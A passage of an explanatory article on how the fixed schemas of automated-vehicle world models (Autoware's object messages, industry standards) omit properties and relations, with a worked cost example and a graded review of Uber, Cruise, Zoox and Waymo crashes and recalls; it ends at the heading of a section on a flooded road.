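# Incomplete world models in automated vehicles: object properties and relations fixed at design time

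## What is a vehicle's world model, and which parts of it are fixed at design time?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for all or part of a trip. The software keeps a world model, an internal record of the vehicle's surroundings that it uses to make predictions and plans. A typical record lists nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians with their positions, sizes and speeds, and places them on a map of the lanes. The planning software gets its information about the street only from this record, so a fact that the record has no place for cannot change the plan, however clearly a camera or laser scanner captured it.

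Engineers differ on where the world model belongs in the software. *A World Model enabling Information Integrity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sanchez, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in a joint laboratory with Renault, found world models in many vehicle architectures. Some architectures place the model in perception (the software that interprets sensor data), some place it in decision-making, and others include it only implicitly. The information usually comes from a detailed map, which supplies the road network, the shape of the carriageway and the traffic rules, and from perception, which detects free space and moving road users.

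A definition of a "scene" from the Technische Universität Braunschweig is a useful starting point for what a world model should contain. In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues describe a scene as a snapshot of the stationary scenery, everything that moves or could move, the state and abilities of the participants, and the relationships among all of these. They add that a scene can be all-encompassing only in a simulated world. On a real road, it is incomplete, partly wrong, and dependent on the observer's viewpoint.

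A vehicle's world model has a schema and contents. The schema is the fixed list of object classes, properties and relations that the model can record. The contents are the values that fill the schema at a given moment, and they change many times a second. Either can be incomplete. When a parked van hides a cyclist, the contents lack an entry that the schema has a place for, and the software will fill it in once the cyclist comes into view. But if the schema has no field for a fact, the model can't record it, even with better sensors and a clearer view.

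A class is a kind of object, such as car or pedestrian. A property is a feature of one object, such as its class, size or speed. A relation links an object to another object or to the road, as when a trailer "is towed by" a car or a row of cones "closes" a lane. An omission occurs when a situation requires a property or relation that the schema lacks.

Designers draw up a schema for an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which they intend the driving system to operate, rather than for the whole world. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from six Austrian and German research organisations and suppliers, cites the definition of the engineering society SAE, which covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road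 features. A simple ODD would be "motorways, by day, without snow". The choice of ODD shapes the schema, though the two are separate decisions. A team that builds for motorways has little reason to spend effort on cyclists, and the white paper names cyclists and pedestrians on highways, where the law forbids them, as typical of what designers could overlook.

### One car, from sensor to plan

Most manufacturers keep their software private, but Autoware is an open-source driving system, and its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the processing chain of version 2.0.0 in detail. Suppose a vehicle running this version comes up behind a car towing a small trailer. The car's right indicator is flashing, and a ladder sticks out over the trailer's tailboard.

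In Autoware's default configuration, object recognition uses only lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points. The cameras are used for traffic lights. The system therefore receives the car and trailer as a few clumps of points, without the flashing indicator, because distance measurements don't record whether a lamp is lit. Other Autoware configurations also use cameras and radar to recognize objects.

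Detection comes next, using two methods in parallel. One is a neural network, CenterPoint, which divides the space around the vehicle into 0.32-metre cells, out to 76.8 metres ahead, behind and to each side. For each object it finds, it outputs a position, a shape and a class, and it keeps only results that score at least 0.35. The other method is geometric. It removes the ground points, then the points that match a stored map of the static surroundings, groups the rest by distance, outlines each group and keeps the groups that lie on lanes. Both methods record an object's position and size, but only the network assigns a class. The resulting object list no longer contains the points. The ladder may have lengthened the trailer's box a little or fallen outside it, but nothing identifies it as a ladder, and the tow bar is missing from the list.

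Designers choose how much a system discards at this stage, and how early. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* documents an older version of Baidu's open-source driving system, whose lidar pipeline starts by using the map to remove every point outside the road surfaces and junctions. It would discard the points from a child on a front lawn before any software had tried to identify them.

In Autoware, the detections go to a tracker, which follows objects from one moment to the next. It also combines results from several detectors or sensors (fusion) and accepts up to twelve input channels. For each batch of detections, it moves its existing tracks forward to the time of the measurement, matches detections to tracks, corrects the matched tracks, deletes old or overlapping ones and starts new ones. The designers set flags for each channel that determine which properties the tracker uses. For example,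 the geometric route may start a new track, but the tracker ignores the size and orientation it reports. Each track gets an identifier and an estimated velocity. Lidar alone could not have provided velocity earlier, because one scan gives only a pose (position and orientation) and a shape. Similarly, under the *Object* message definition for the Robot Operating System (ROS), the open-source framework on which Autoware runs, software may assume valid speed and acceleration only once an object is tracked. Ten times a second, the tracker passes on one smoothed estimate per object, which does not include any disagreement among the detectors.

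The prediction module then lays possible future paths for the car along the lanes of the map. Its output message omits two fields found in *TrackedObjectKinematics*, the ROS definition of a tracked object's motion data. One is a flag for whether the object is stationary, and the other is a code for whether its orientation is unknown, fully known, or known only up to a reversal of front and back. A planner that uses the output message therefore receives the car's heading without the warning that it might be back to front. One of Autoware's planners, which is based on a diffusion model, avoids this loss by taking the tracked objects directly.

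A vehicle that predicts motion only along lanes could hit someone who ignores the rules. To avoid this, Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles*, advise using lanes only to supplement what the tracker measured, and keeping the original tracks.

Planning makes the last selection, based on the vehicle's route. In the scene-and-situation paper, Ulbrich and colleagues describe a bicycle on a physically separate bike lane alongside the road. If the vehicle plans to drive straight on at the next junction, it may be able to ignore the bicycle. If it plans to turn right across the bike lane, the bicycle matters a great deal. Planning can make a different selection a minute later, but it can't select a field that the schema never included.

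### What the object message can hold

Autoware's *Perception* prints the format of the finished record, a message named PredictedObjects. Apart from a header, the message is a list of objects, and every object on it has these fields and no others:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| object_id | An identifier for the object |
| existence_probability | The probability that the object is really there |
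| classification: label, probability | One or more class labels, each with a probability |
| kinematics: initial_pose_with_covariance | Position and orientation, with their uncertainty |
| kinematics: initial_twist_with_covariance | Linear and turning speed, with their uncertainty |
| kinematics: initial_acceleration_with_covariance | Acceleration, with its uncertainty |
| kinematics: predicted_paths (path, time_step, confidence) | Possible future paths, each a series of poses at a fixed time step with a confidence value |
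| shape: type, footprint, dimensions | The outline and measurements of the object |

The label can take twelve values, defined in ROS's *ObjectClassification*. Eight are kinds of object: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian and animal. Another three describe what an object means for the vehicle: a hazard, something it can safely drive over (such as a leaf), and something it can safely drive under (such as an overpass). The last is "unknown". The shape, defined in ROS's *Shape*, can be a box, a cylinder, or a polygon with a height.

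This is enough for a great deal of ordinary driving, but the message cannot hold some everyday facts about road users. It cannot record that the car's indicator is flashing, because it has no field for lights. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb with a white cane is labelled only "pedestrian", because the schema has no property that would distinguish a blind pedestrian. The message also cannot record that the car is towing the trailer. "Trailer" exists as a class, and both objects have identifiers, but no field of one object can contain the identifier of another, so the message has no relations between objects. It has no explicit relations to the road either. A planner has to work out which lane the car occupies from the car's position and the map, and it can hardly work out what the car is towing in the same way.

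The Braunschweig definition of a scene includes relationships among its elements, and the same paper shows a working implementation that links vehicles to lanes, so relations are missing from this message but not from all world models. The message is also only part of Autoware's world model. Planning separately receives traffic light states, a grid that marks free, occupied and unseen areas, and the remaining obstacle points. With these points, the vehicle can stop for an object that fits no class. None of the three inputs has a place to record the indicator, the cane or the towing.

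Even the obstacle points reflect decisions about what counts as an obstacle. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, they should include kerbs, bollards, trees and walls, and exclude grass, splashing water, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags. Most drivers would agree with this list, but it is still a judgement that designers made before the vehicle encountered any of these objects.

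The schema also changes, but far more slowly than the contents, which change ten times a second within the same fields. ROS's *Changelog for package autoware_perception_msgs* records that version 1.8.0 of Autoware's message definitions, released in May 2025, added a field for predicted future states to the traffic-light message. Before then, Autoware had no standard field for passing the planner a prediction of when a light would turn red. The package had reached version 1.13.0 by May 2026.

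### Fields that suppliers share

Carmakers usually buy radars, cameras and often complete perception units from suppliers, so the schema of a vehicle's world model depends partly on what data those products output. For example, ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object* message, which describes an object detected by one radar, contains eight class scores: car, truck, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard and unknown. It has no score for bus or trailer, both of which are in Autoware's list of classes. The vehicle's software therefore cannot use these scores to distinguish a bus from a truck, even if the radar's echoes might reveal the difference.

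Industry standards let firms share such lists. ISO 23150 specifies the logical interface between a vehicle's sensors and the unit that fuses their data. The Open Simulation Interface, maintained by the automotive standards body ASAM, gives simulators and driving software a shared description of objects and sensor data. Because suppliers fill the same fields that carmakers write their fusion software to use, either can change partners without starting again. Firms can still exchange a property outside the agreed list, but they have to arrange it privately, and every other tool in the chain must be updated to handle it.

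The European standards organisation ETSI similarly defines, in its specification TS 103 324, a message that vehicles use to share what their sensors have detected. A script generates the ROS versions of this message from the specification's own files, including the one for perceived objects, so a field missing from the standard is also missing from the generated code unless someone deliberately adds it.

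Some parts of the world model, however, were more standardised than others. In their paper on scenes and situations, Ulbrich and colleagues judged that the perception interfaces, such as object lists and occupancy grids, were more or less settled, while the interfaces of later steps, where software models context, were still quite vague. If they were right, developers agreed on which properties to list for single objects well before they agreed on how to represent relations.

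### Why designers fix a schema at all

There are strong practical reasons to use a fixed list in a system of separate modules. The alternative would be a world model that records whatever turns out to matter. Neural networks trained to predict how a scene will develop partly achieve this, and a later section discusses them.

The most obvious reason to fix parts of the world model at design time is that dozens of programs, often written by different teams, read and write it and must interpret each number the same way. According to the 2017 architecture paper by Ulbrich and colleagues, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls for modularity, precisely defined interfaces, testability and the avoidance of unnecessary complexity. Autoware's designers likewise want a platform that others can extend, with clear boundaries between modules, and they explicitly do not aim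 for a perception system that solves every conceivable complex case. In *New perception architecture*, a discussion of Autoware's message types on the ROS community forum, one developer urged the others to improve an existing object message before inventing another.

Changing a definition becomes dangerous once many programs depend on it. The documentation of RWTH Aachen's *perception_interfaces 1.0.0*, a set of message definitions for automated driving, describes a format that stores an object's state as a row of numbers, with a separate definition of what each number means. If someone reorders that definition, ROS may not detect the change, because the message file's checksum can stay the same. One program could then read a speed where another had written a position. The documentation calls for "extreme care" with any such change.

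Of the reasons the schema is fixed at design time, labelling involves the most human work. A detector learns its classes from recordings in which people have marked the objects, so it has no examples of a class or property that nobody marked. Marko and colleagues describe the training data as an implicit specification of what perception should detect. To add "carries a white cane" to the schema, a company would have to go back over its recordings, find and mark the canes, and probably collect more recordings, since canes are rare.

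At ten updates a second, the vehicle also has only a tenth of a second to finish computing each one, and more data takes longer to process. Autoware's designers warn that the processing time of their geometric method grows with the number of points and images, and they advise against using it where time is critical. Ulbrich and colleagues likewise give reduced computational complexity as a reason to select relevant information.

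A short schema also reduces the amount of testing, though it doesn't make the road any simpler. Marko and colleagues point out that even one ODD has too many possible properties and behaviours to test every combination. Each new yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations.

Some omissions are small and reversible. In Autoware's *Resolve "Clarify meaning of pose in ObjectKinematics messages"*, a proposed change to an earlier version of the code, developers removed the uncertainty of an object's rotation from the message because it was "not relevant for now". This was a sensible reason, based on the state of the software at the time rather than on what the roads might contain. Today's message can include this uncertainty again.

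### The problem as the white paper states it

In a longer discussion of how a vehicle can decide safely on incomplete and inaccurate data, Marko and colleagues briefly list four sources of uncertain information. Sensors have limited accuracy, so the vehicle can miss objects or detect some that are not there. The internal world model is a data structure that designers specify at design time, and nobody can guarantee that it is "complete with respect to all needed object properties and relations". The vehicle has to predict the movement of other road users, largely from statistics. External data, such as maps and messages from other vehicles, may be out of date, wrong or malicious.

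The white paper bases its claim about the world model on its earlier argument about the ODD. According to that argument, designers have to divide the world into relevant and irrelevant parts because a specification must be finite, yet anything physically possible can happen on a road. The paper doesn't prove that this reasoning extends from conditions to properties and relations, and it gives no crash as an example, so at this point it raises a reasonable concern but does little to support it. The strength of that concern depends on whether a world model can be complete enough to be useful, and on what crash investigations have found.

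The white paper then divides the challenge into five tasks: determine the statistical confidence of sensor data, do the same for predictions, extend prediction to all safety-relevant cases, rate the trustworthiness of external sources, and devise decision algorithms that cope with uncertain and incomplete information. None of these tasks specifically addresses the world model fixed at design time, although it could fall under the general request for better decision algorithms.

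A likely explanation is the format of the record. Autoware's message can store uncertainty about a position as a covariance, about a class as a probability, and about a future path as a confidence value. Each of these numbers is attached to a field, so the message cannot store uncertainty about a relation that has no field. Even an algorithm that correctly weighs every uncertainty in the message will give the missing relation no weight.

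## How does a missing property or relation lead to a wrong decision?

Suppose an object lies in the lane ahead, and the vehicle records it as "unknown object, 0.4 m, stationary". It could be a concrete block, for which the vehicle should brake, or an empty bag, which it can safely drive over. The schema has no field for rigidity, so the block and the bag produce the same record.

A missing property or relation can cause aliasing, in which two situations that call for different actions produce the same internal record. The term is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) uses the term for states of the environment that "appear identical but require different actions".

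A planner that uses only the record treats the block and the bag alike because their records are the same. If no action is acceptable for both, the planner will choose wrongly for at least one of them. Choosing randomly between braking and driving on doesn't help, because on average the result is no better than always taking the better of the two actions.

Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, a preprint, gives the general formula. Take all the world states h that produce one record, with probabilities p(h), and let cost(h, a) be the cost of action a in state h. The average loss that results from merging them is:

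min over a of Σ p(h) · cost(h, a) − Σ p(h) · min over a of cost(h, a)

The left-hand term is the cost of the best single action for the whole group of states, and the right-hand term is the cost if each state could have its own best action. The difference is zero exactly when all the states that can occur share a best action. Huang does not claim the formula is new and traces it to statistical work of the 1950s.

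Most merging is therefore harmless, and much of it is deliberate. An automated vehicle should drive the same way around two cars that differ only in their number plates. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that condensing a large description of the world makes planning tractable, and that merging only identical situations helps little when no two are exactly alike. A later section covers the formal theory of which omissions are harmless.

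### Why better sensors or a better planner don't help

Better sensors can't fill a field that the schema lacks. Even if engineers added a sensor that can distinguish concrete from plastic, the planner would still receive the same record.

A better sensor helps when the measurements themselves are ambiguous. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) defines this kind of aliasing as two different scenes producing the same observation even without noise. Another sensor or viewpoint may distinguish them. In the example, however, the sensor measures the difference and the software then discards it.

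Huang makes a similar distinction using the "belief state", the probability of each possible world state given everything an agent has observed and done. Control theorists showed in the 1960s that a belief state contains enough information for the best possible decisions, even if the sensors detect only part of the world. A representation can therefore lack information needed for those decisions only if it is coarser than the belief state, as a short list of objects usually is.

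A better planner would still have the same input, but memory can sometimes help. In the simulated world of *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013), a program has to uncover a green block and pick it up. When it looks at a red block, its current input doesn't show whether that block is in the way. If it has a record of having just looked up from the green block, it can infer that the red one is on top. Similarly, a vehicle's record of the object drifting sideways two seconds ago is evidence that the object is light. The vehicle has this evidence only because its schema has a field for speed. If the bag has lain still since it came into view, its whole history of records matches that of a heavy block.

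The vehicle might also avoid the choice. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes an early algorithm that identified aliased states and kept away from them. On the road, this could mean changing lanes. If the next lane is free and changing into it is acceptable for both block and bag, the vehicle can take the same action for either, and the missing field does little harm. If a lorry occupies the next lane, the right action depends on the missing field again.

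### The block and the bag in numbers

The following penalties are invented, and their units are arbitrary. Braking hard has a penalty even when the object is a bag, because it could injure a passenger or cause the car behind to hit the vehicle.

| Action | Concrete block | Empty bag |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 5 |

Let p be the chance that an object with this record is a block. Driving on has an average loss of 1,000p and braking has a loss of 5, so the vehicle should brake if p exceeds 0.5%. If the schema included rigidity and the recorded value were correct, the vehicle would brake only for blocks, and the average loss would be 5p.

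| Chance of a block (p) | Best action without rigidity | Average cost without rigidity | Average cost with rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Brake | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | Either | 5 | 0.025 |
| 0.2% | Drive on | 2 | 0.01 |

At p = 1%, the vehicle brakes hard at every encounter, and 99 of every 100 stops are needless. At p = 0.2%, it drives over everything and hits a block once in every 500 encounters. The same omission causes needless braking in the first case and collisions in the second, although the planner chooses the available action with the lowest expected loss in both. Making the vehicle less ready to brake would reduce complaints about needless stops but cause more collisions.

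Huang shows that if two mistakes are equally bad, merging two states does the most harm when they are equally likely. Here, hitting a block is far worse than braking for a bag, so the omission does the most harm at the 0.5% threshold, when one object in 200 is a block. A property can therefore be well worth recording even if it rarely changes the right action.

The field would help even if some labels were wrong. Suppose that perception wrongly labels one block in 100 as soft and five bags in 100 as rigid. At p = 1%, the average cost would be about 0.40, which is eight times the cost with perfect labels but less than a tenth of the cost without the field.

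This assumes that somebody knows p, which the vehicle's logs can't supply if they never recorded rigidity. The logs may contain 40,000 entries for "unknown object, 0.4 m, stationary", but those entries would be the same whether 400 of the objects were blocks or 80. Huang constructs a similar case in which two environments generate identical observations, but the merged states require different actions in only one of them. If the two environments are equally likely beforehand and the logs omit the loss from each decision, no statistical test can distinguish the environments better than chance.

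Logs that include the outcome of each decision can only partly help. If the vehicle drives over the object, a jolt reveals a block, but if it stops short, the log doesn't show whether it needed to. A vehicle that always brakes would therefore collect no evidence that blocks had become rare. For this reason, Huang requires both feedback on losses and a way to estimate the loss from actions not taken. A company that has kept its camera footage could have people count the blocks in it, but only after somebody has realised that rigidity matters.

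### Five kinds of omission

Omissions differ in which part of the schema is missing. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of omission | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing class | The schema has cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no horse riders | The record describes a horse and rider as a cyclist, and the vehicle overtakes too closely |
| Missing property | The schema has no field for whether a lorry's load is secure | The vehicle follows a lorry carrying loose planks at its normal distance |
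| Too few values | The road surface can be only "dry" or "wet" | On ice, the record contains "wet", and the vehicle brakes too late |
| Missing relation | Two people carry a pane of glass across the road, and the schema can't link them | The record contains two pedestrians four metres apart, and the vehicle steers for the gap |
| Changeable property treated as constant | The map fixes the direction of each lane, but police have reversed one after a football match | The vehicle enters the lane against the traffic |

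Developers usually list the relevant classes by example. Marko and colleagues warn that objects people consider unimportant can matter a great deal to an automated system. An example is an empty bag, which most drivers hardly notice.

A property missing from one schema may be present in another. The Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::StationaryObject::Classification Struct Reference* lists optional fields for a stationary object's main material and that material's density, which could help distinguish concrete from plastic. Other fields in the list can record which lanes the object occupies and the percentage of its width in each. Autoware's object message does not include this relation, so the planner has to work it out.

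Software can also lose values when it converts one format into another. Autoware's radar adapter, which translates radar detections into the system's own object format, relabels motorcycles and bicycles as cars by default because, according to the documentation, radar tends to mistake distant cars for two-wheelers. This corrects a common error, but it also removes the radar's evidence when the object really is a motorcycle. The adapter also relabels hazards as "unknown" because its documentation says "hazard" is not a valid label. ROS's current message definition includes that label, so the adapter's list may be out of date. Users can change both settings, and other sensors may supply the right class.

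The opposite change is to split one value into several. The grid in Sanchez's thesis uses the usual states of free, occupied and unknown, but subdivides "unknown" by adding "neutralized" and "safe" areas, so a planner can treat some unseen areas differently from others.

Designers sometimes record how the vehicle should treat an object instead of the property that explains why. For example, Autoware's label for things that are safe to drive over could separate the bag from the block without recording rigidity. This simplifies the model, but it can group objects that the vehicle needs to tell apart. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) cites a 1996 example by McCallum in which merging states that share a best action can make the best overall policy impossible to recover. On the road, a leaf and a sheet of wet cardboard might both be safe to drive over at a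 steady speed, but the vehicle could slide if it has to brake while its wheels are on the cardboard.

Missing relations are particularly hard to spot by checking a record field by field. In the glass example, the record has the correct class, position, size and speed for both pedestrians.

### Faults that resemble an omission

A vehicle can also hit the concrete block for reasons unrelated to its schema. Heavy rain might hide the block from the lidar, a sensing error that leaves the record with no object. The schema might have a field for rigidity that the perception software fills with "soft", which is a misclassification. Or the field might correctly contain "rigid" but the planner does not use it, perhaps because its programmers let the vehicle drive over anything lower than half a metre.

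One can separate these cases by supposing that someone who knows everything about the scene fills in every field correctly, and that an ideal planner then uses every field. If the vehicle would now make the right choice, the fault was in sensing, classification or planning. If the information still would not determine the right choice, the schema omits something the decision requires. The distinction matters because a cleaner lens or more training data may correct a sensing error or a misclassification, but neither adds a field to the schema.

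It is not always easy to distinguish a gap in the schema from a misclassification. If the record describes a horse and rider as a cyclist, an investigator may call it a misclassification, even though the schema had no correct label except perhaps "unknown". Whether a property is missing also depends on which record one examines. For example, planners that read only Autoware's prediction message don't receive its flag for stationary objects, but the tracker already computes the value, which makes this omission one of the easier ones to repair.

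### Three kinds of uncertainty

Safety engineers often describe what a system doesn't know as uncertainty, and they commonly distinguish two kinds. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes aleatoric uncertainty as inherent randomness that more data cannot reduce, such as whether a pedestrian will suddenly appear in the lane. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts it with epistemic uncertainty, which results from the model's limitations.

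Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a third kind. The two Bosch researchers define the terms as follows:

- Aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty is the randomness of a process as a model represents it. It is irreducible for a given choice of model.
- Epistemic uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge about the model, or an inexact match between the model and the physical system. Further observation can reduce it.
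- Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance, within the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. To reduce it, developers have to analyse the domain again and extend the model.

A model of a universe with two planets can have three kinds of uncertainty. If the model gives only the probability of finding a planet in some region, there is aleatory uncertainty about where the planet is at a given moment. If astronomers have made few observations, the probabilities themselves are inexact, which is epistemic uncertainty. If there is a third planet that the model doesn't include, the uncertainty is ontological. More measurements of the two known planets may reveal that something is wrong, but the model will remain wrong until somebody adds the third.

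Under these definitions, an omission is a form of ontological uncertainty, because the vehicle's model cannot represent a relevant aspect of the world. Treating omissions as epistemic could wrongly suggest that more driving will fix them, when it only adds entries with the same fields.

An omission may be unknown only relative to the vehicle's world model. Autoware's developers surely know that plastic bags are soft, so for them a missing rigidity field would be a known gap. Gansch and Adee accept that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. They suggest asking whether a model is inaccurate (epistemic) or incorrect (ontological).

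If a planner has no rigidity field, the 1% chance of a block looks like aleatory uncertainty, because nothing in the record can reduce it. Adding rigidity to the schema removes most of that uncertainty from each encounter. Gansch and Adee's qualification "for a given choice of model" is important because what appears to be chance may result from a property the model omits.

### Is it enough to reserve some probability for the unknown?

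One objection is that designers don't need to list every cause of trouble, because they could set aside some probability for causes outside the schema and include it in the planner's calculations.

Gansch and Adee use such a reserve in an example of safety analysis at design time, in which a camera system can recognise only cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it meets will be cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% unknown, and that it will report nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and 70% of unknown objects. On these figures, an object that the system fails to report is more likely to be unknown (7% of all objects) than to be a car or pedestrian (about 4%). The numbers are only illustrative, and the published probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but designers can still use the method to find where a short list of classes could be dangerous.

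A reserve can also improve the vehicle's decisions. Suppose the true chance of a block is 1%. A planner that assumed every such object was a bag would drive on, at an average loss of 10. If it used the correct probability, it would brake and reduce the average loss to 5. Recording rigidity would reduce it to 0.05, because the planner could brake only for the blocks. No estimate of p can achieve this, since it applies equally to every object with the same record and the planner must therefore choose one action for all of them.

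The planner also needs a measure of how bad each action's outcome would be if the unknown cause were present. This is easy in the block example, because the cause is identified as a block. But "something unknown" could be a paper bag or a fallen power cable, which call for different responses.

The pane of glass between two pedestrians is even harder to handle, because the record contains no unknown object to which the planner could assign the probability. Designers could make the planner allow for any two pedestrians carrying something between them, but that means adding the missing relation to the schema, and the vehicle would have little evidence of when it holds. Reserving probability only for "something is wrong" gives the planner no particular reason to avoid the gap between these two people.

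A vehicle whose model lacks a relevant property or relation could still slow down whenever it is near pedestrians. This general caution is useful when a single action with little downside suits every possibility. But the allowance for unmodelled possibilities never falls to zero, so a planner that gave it enough weight would drive slowly everywhere. Marko and colleagues warn that worst-case assumptions about other road users can reduce a vehicle's performance so much that people around it overtake dangerously, which increases the risk on the road again.

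## Which crashes and recalls point to something missing from the model?

In an invented example, readers can compare what happened on the road with what the vehicle's software recorded. After a real crash, outsiders usually know only what happened on the road. Accident investigators sometimes obtain the vehicle's logs, and companies sometimes explain what their software had recorded, but for most recent failures the best public source is a recall filing.

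In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, on a standard form. It has spaces for the defect, its cause, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, but none for the schema of the vehicle's world model. The word "recall" is a little misleading for robotaxis (driverless taxis), because the company usually owns every car and can update the software without calling any of them in.

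The evidence for an omission therefore varies a great deal from case to case. The grades used here are:

- Strong: investigators or the company identified something relevant that the software did not represent.
- Moderate: the public account fits an omission somewhat better than it fits other explanations.
- Weak: the public account fits an omission and other explanations about equally well, or gives too little detail to choose.
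- Contrary: the public account indicates that the software had the relevant property or relation and failed for another reason.

A grade covers only whether something was missing from the model. A distracted safety driver or a badly chosen braking rule may have contributed more to a crash than even a well-documented omission.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any marked crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a report in 2019 that reconstructed almost second by second what the car's software had recorded.

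The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, switching between classes several times, but never as a pedestrian. It could predict that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane, but it assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as standing still. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a series of objects that were either stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane.

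The software predicted only 1.2 seconds before the impact that a bicycle would be fully in the car's path. Its designers had programmed it to delay emergency manoeuvres for one second while it checked for a false alarm. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision.

The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. Near a crossing, the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road, but elsewhere it assigned no goal. This is strong evidence of an omission, of the kind in which a field has too few values. In a different fault, the part of the software that predicted paths didn't use an object's tracking history, even though the software still had a continuous track of the object moving across the road.

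The missing goal may not have been decisive. According to the NTSB, the software could use a pedestrian's measured movement to predict her path away from a crossing, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. A correct and steady label might therefore have been enough, even without the goal. The one-second delay was a planning decision, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after its class changed.

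### Cruise: a bus with the relation and a pedestrian without a record

On 23 March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible middle, so an obvious guess would be that the software could not represent a vehicle that bends.

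Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, gave nearly the opposite explanation in a blog post. The car had earlier observed both sections, and the software had recorded them as connected. It predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front one. When the rear section hid the front from view, the software relied on what it expected the front to do and gave too little weight to the rear section, which was visibly braking. Cruise updated its fleet within two days and recalled 300 vehicles in April.

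The evidence here is against an omission from the model. Cruise's schema included a relation that many object lists lack, and that relation contributed to the crash because the software gave more weight to an inference based on it than to a direct measurement. A simpler record, containing only a large vehicle slowing down ahead, would probably have made the car brake sooner.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that analysed the data for Cruise, concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and was programmed to move out of traffic after one. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor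 tracked her after the collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed how they responded after a crash.

Exponent's finding shows that the software had a field for the type of collision and filled it in incorrectly. A correct value might have kept the car still, which would make this a misclassification. But whether the car should have moved also depended on whether someone was under it, and the public account doesn't establish that the software's record could hold that fact. Misclassification and omission are both plausible explanations, so the evidence for an omission is weak.

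A related recall shows how a vehicle can lose track of a person its model is able to represent. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported that when its vehicle was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second with someone lying right beside it, it could in rare cases set off without continuing to detect that person. Zoox attributed the risk to a loss of tracking, which is a gap in the model's contents. It added that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, so protection did not depend on the object list alone.

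### Waymo's towed pickup and utility pole

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup.

Waymo explained in a February 2024 blog post that its software had wrongly predicted the towed pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The company had updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January, and it recalled 444 vehicles. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), a report on a later recall, similarly describes the fault as inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement.

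A car's orientation is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but a towed pickup goes where the truck pulling it goes. If the model included the relation "is towed by", the prediction software would have a reason to ignore the pickup's orientation. Two cars made the same error within minutes, which suggests a systematic fault rather than a momentary sensing problem. However, Waymo's software may already have represented towing but failed to detect it at such an odd angle, or it may have applied the relation only to vehicles that were roughly in line. Waymo didn't specify in its explanation whether the update added a relation or adjusted a prediction. The incident is therefore moderate evidence that the model lacked a towing relation.

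In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it struck a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The alley had no kerb, and its poles stood at road level. According to Waymo's recall filing for 672 vehicles, the software had given the pole too low a "damage score", and the map had not included the alley's hard edge. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the map.

A damage score serves much the same purpose as the rigidity field in the example of the concrete block and the empty bag. Waymo's schema had the field, but the software put the wrong value in it. The missing edge was a gap in the map's contents, since Waymo could add the edge once it knew of the problem. The evidence therefore counts against an omission from the schema, although a short news summary of the crash (car fails to avoid pole) would be consistent with one. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls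 thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* mentions another Waymo recall, of 1,212 vehicles in 2025, after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, but its description is too general to grade.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

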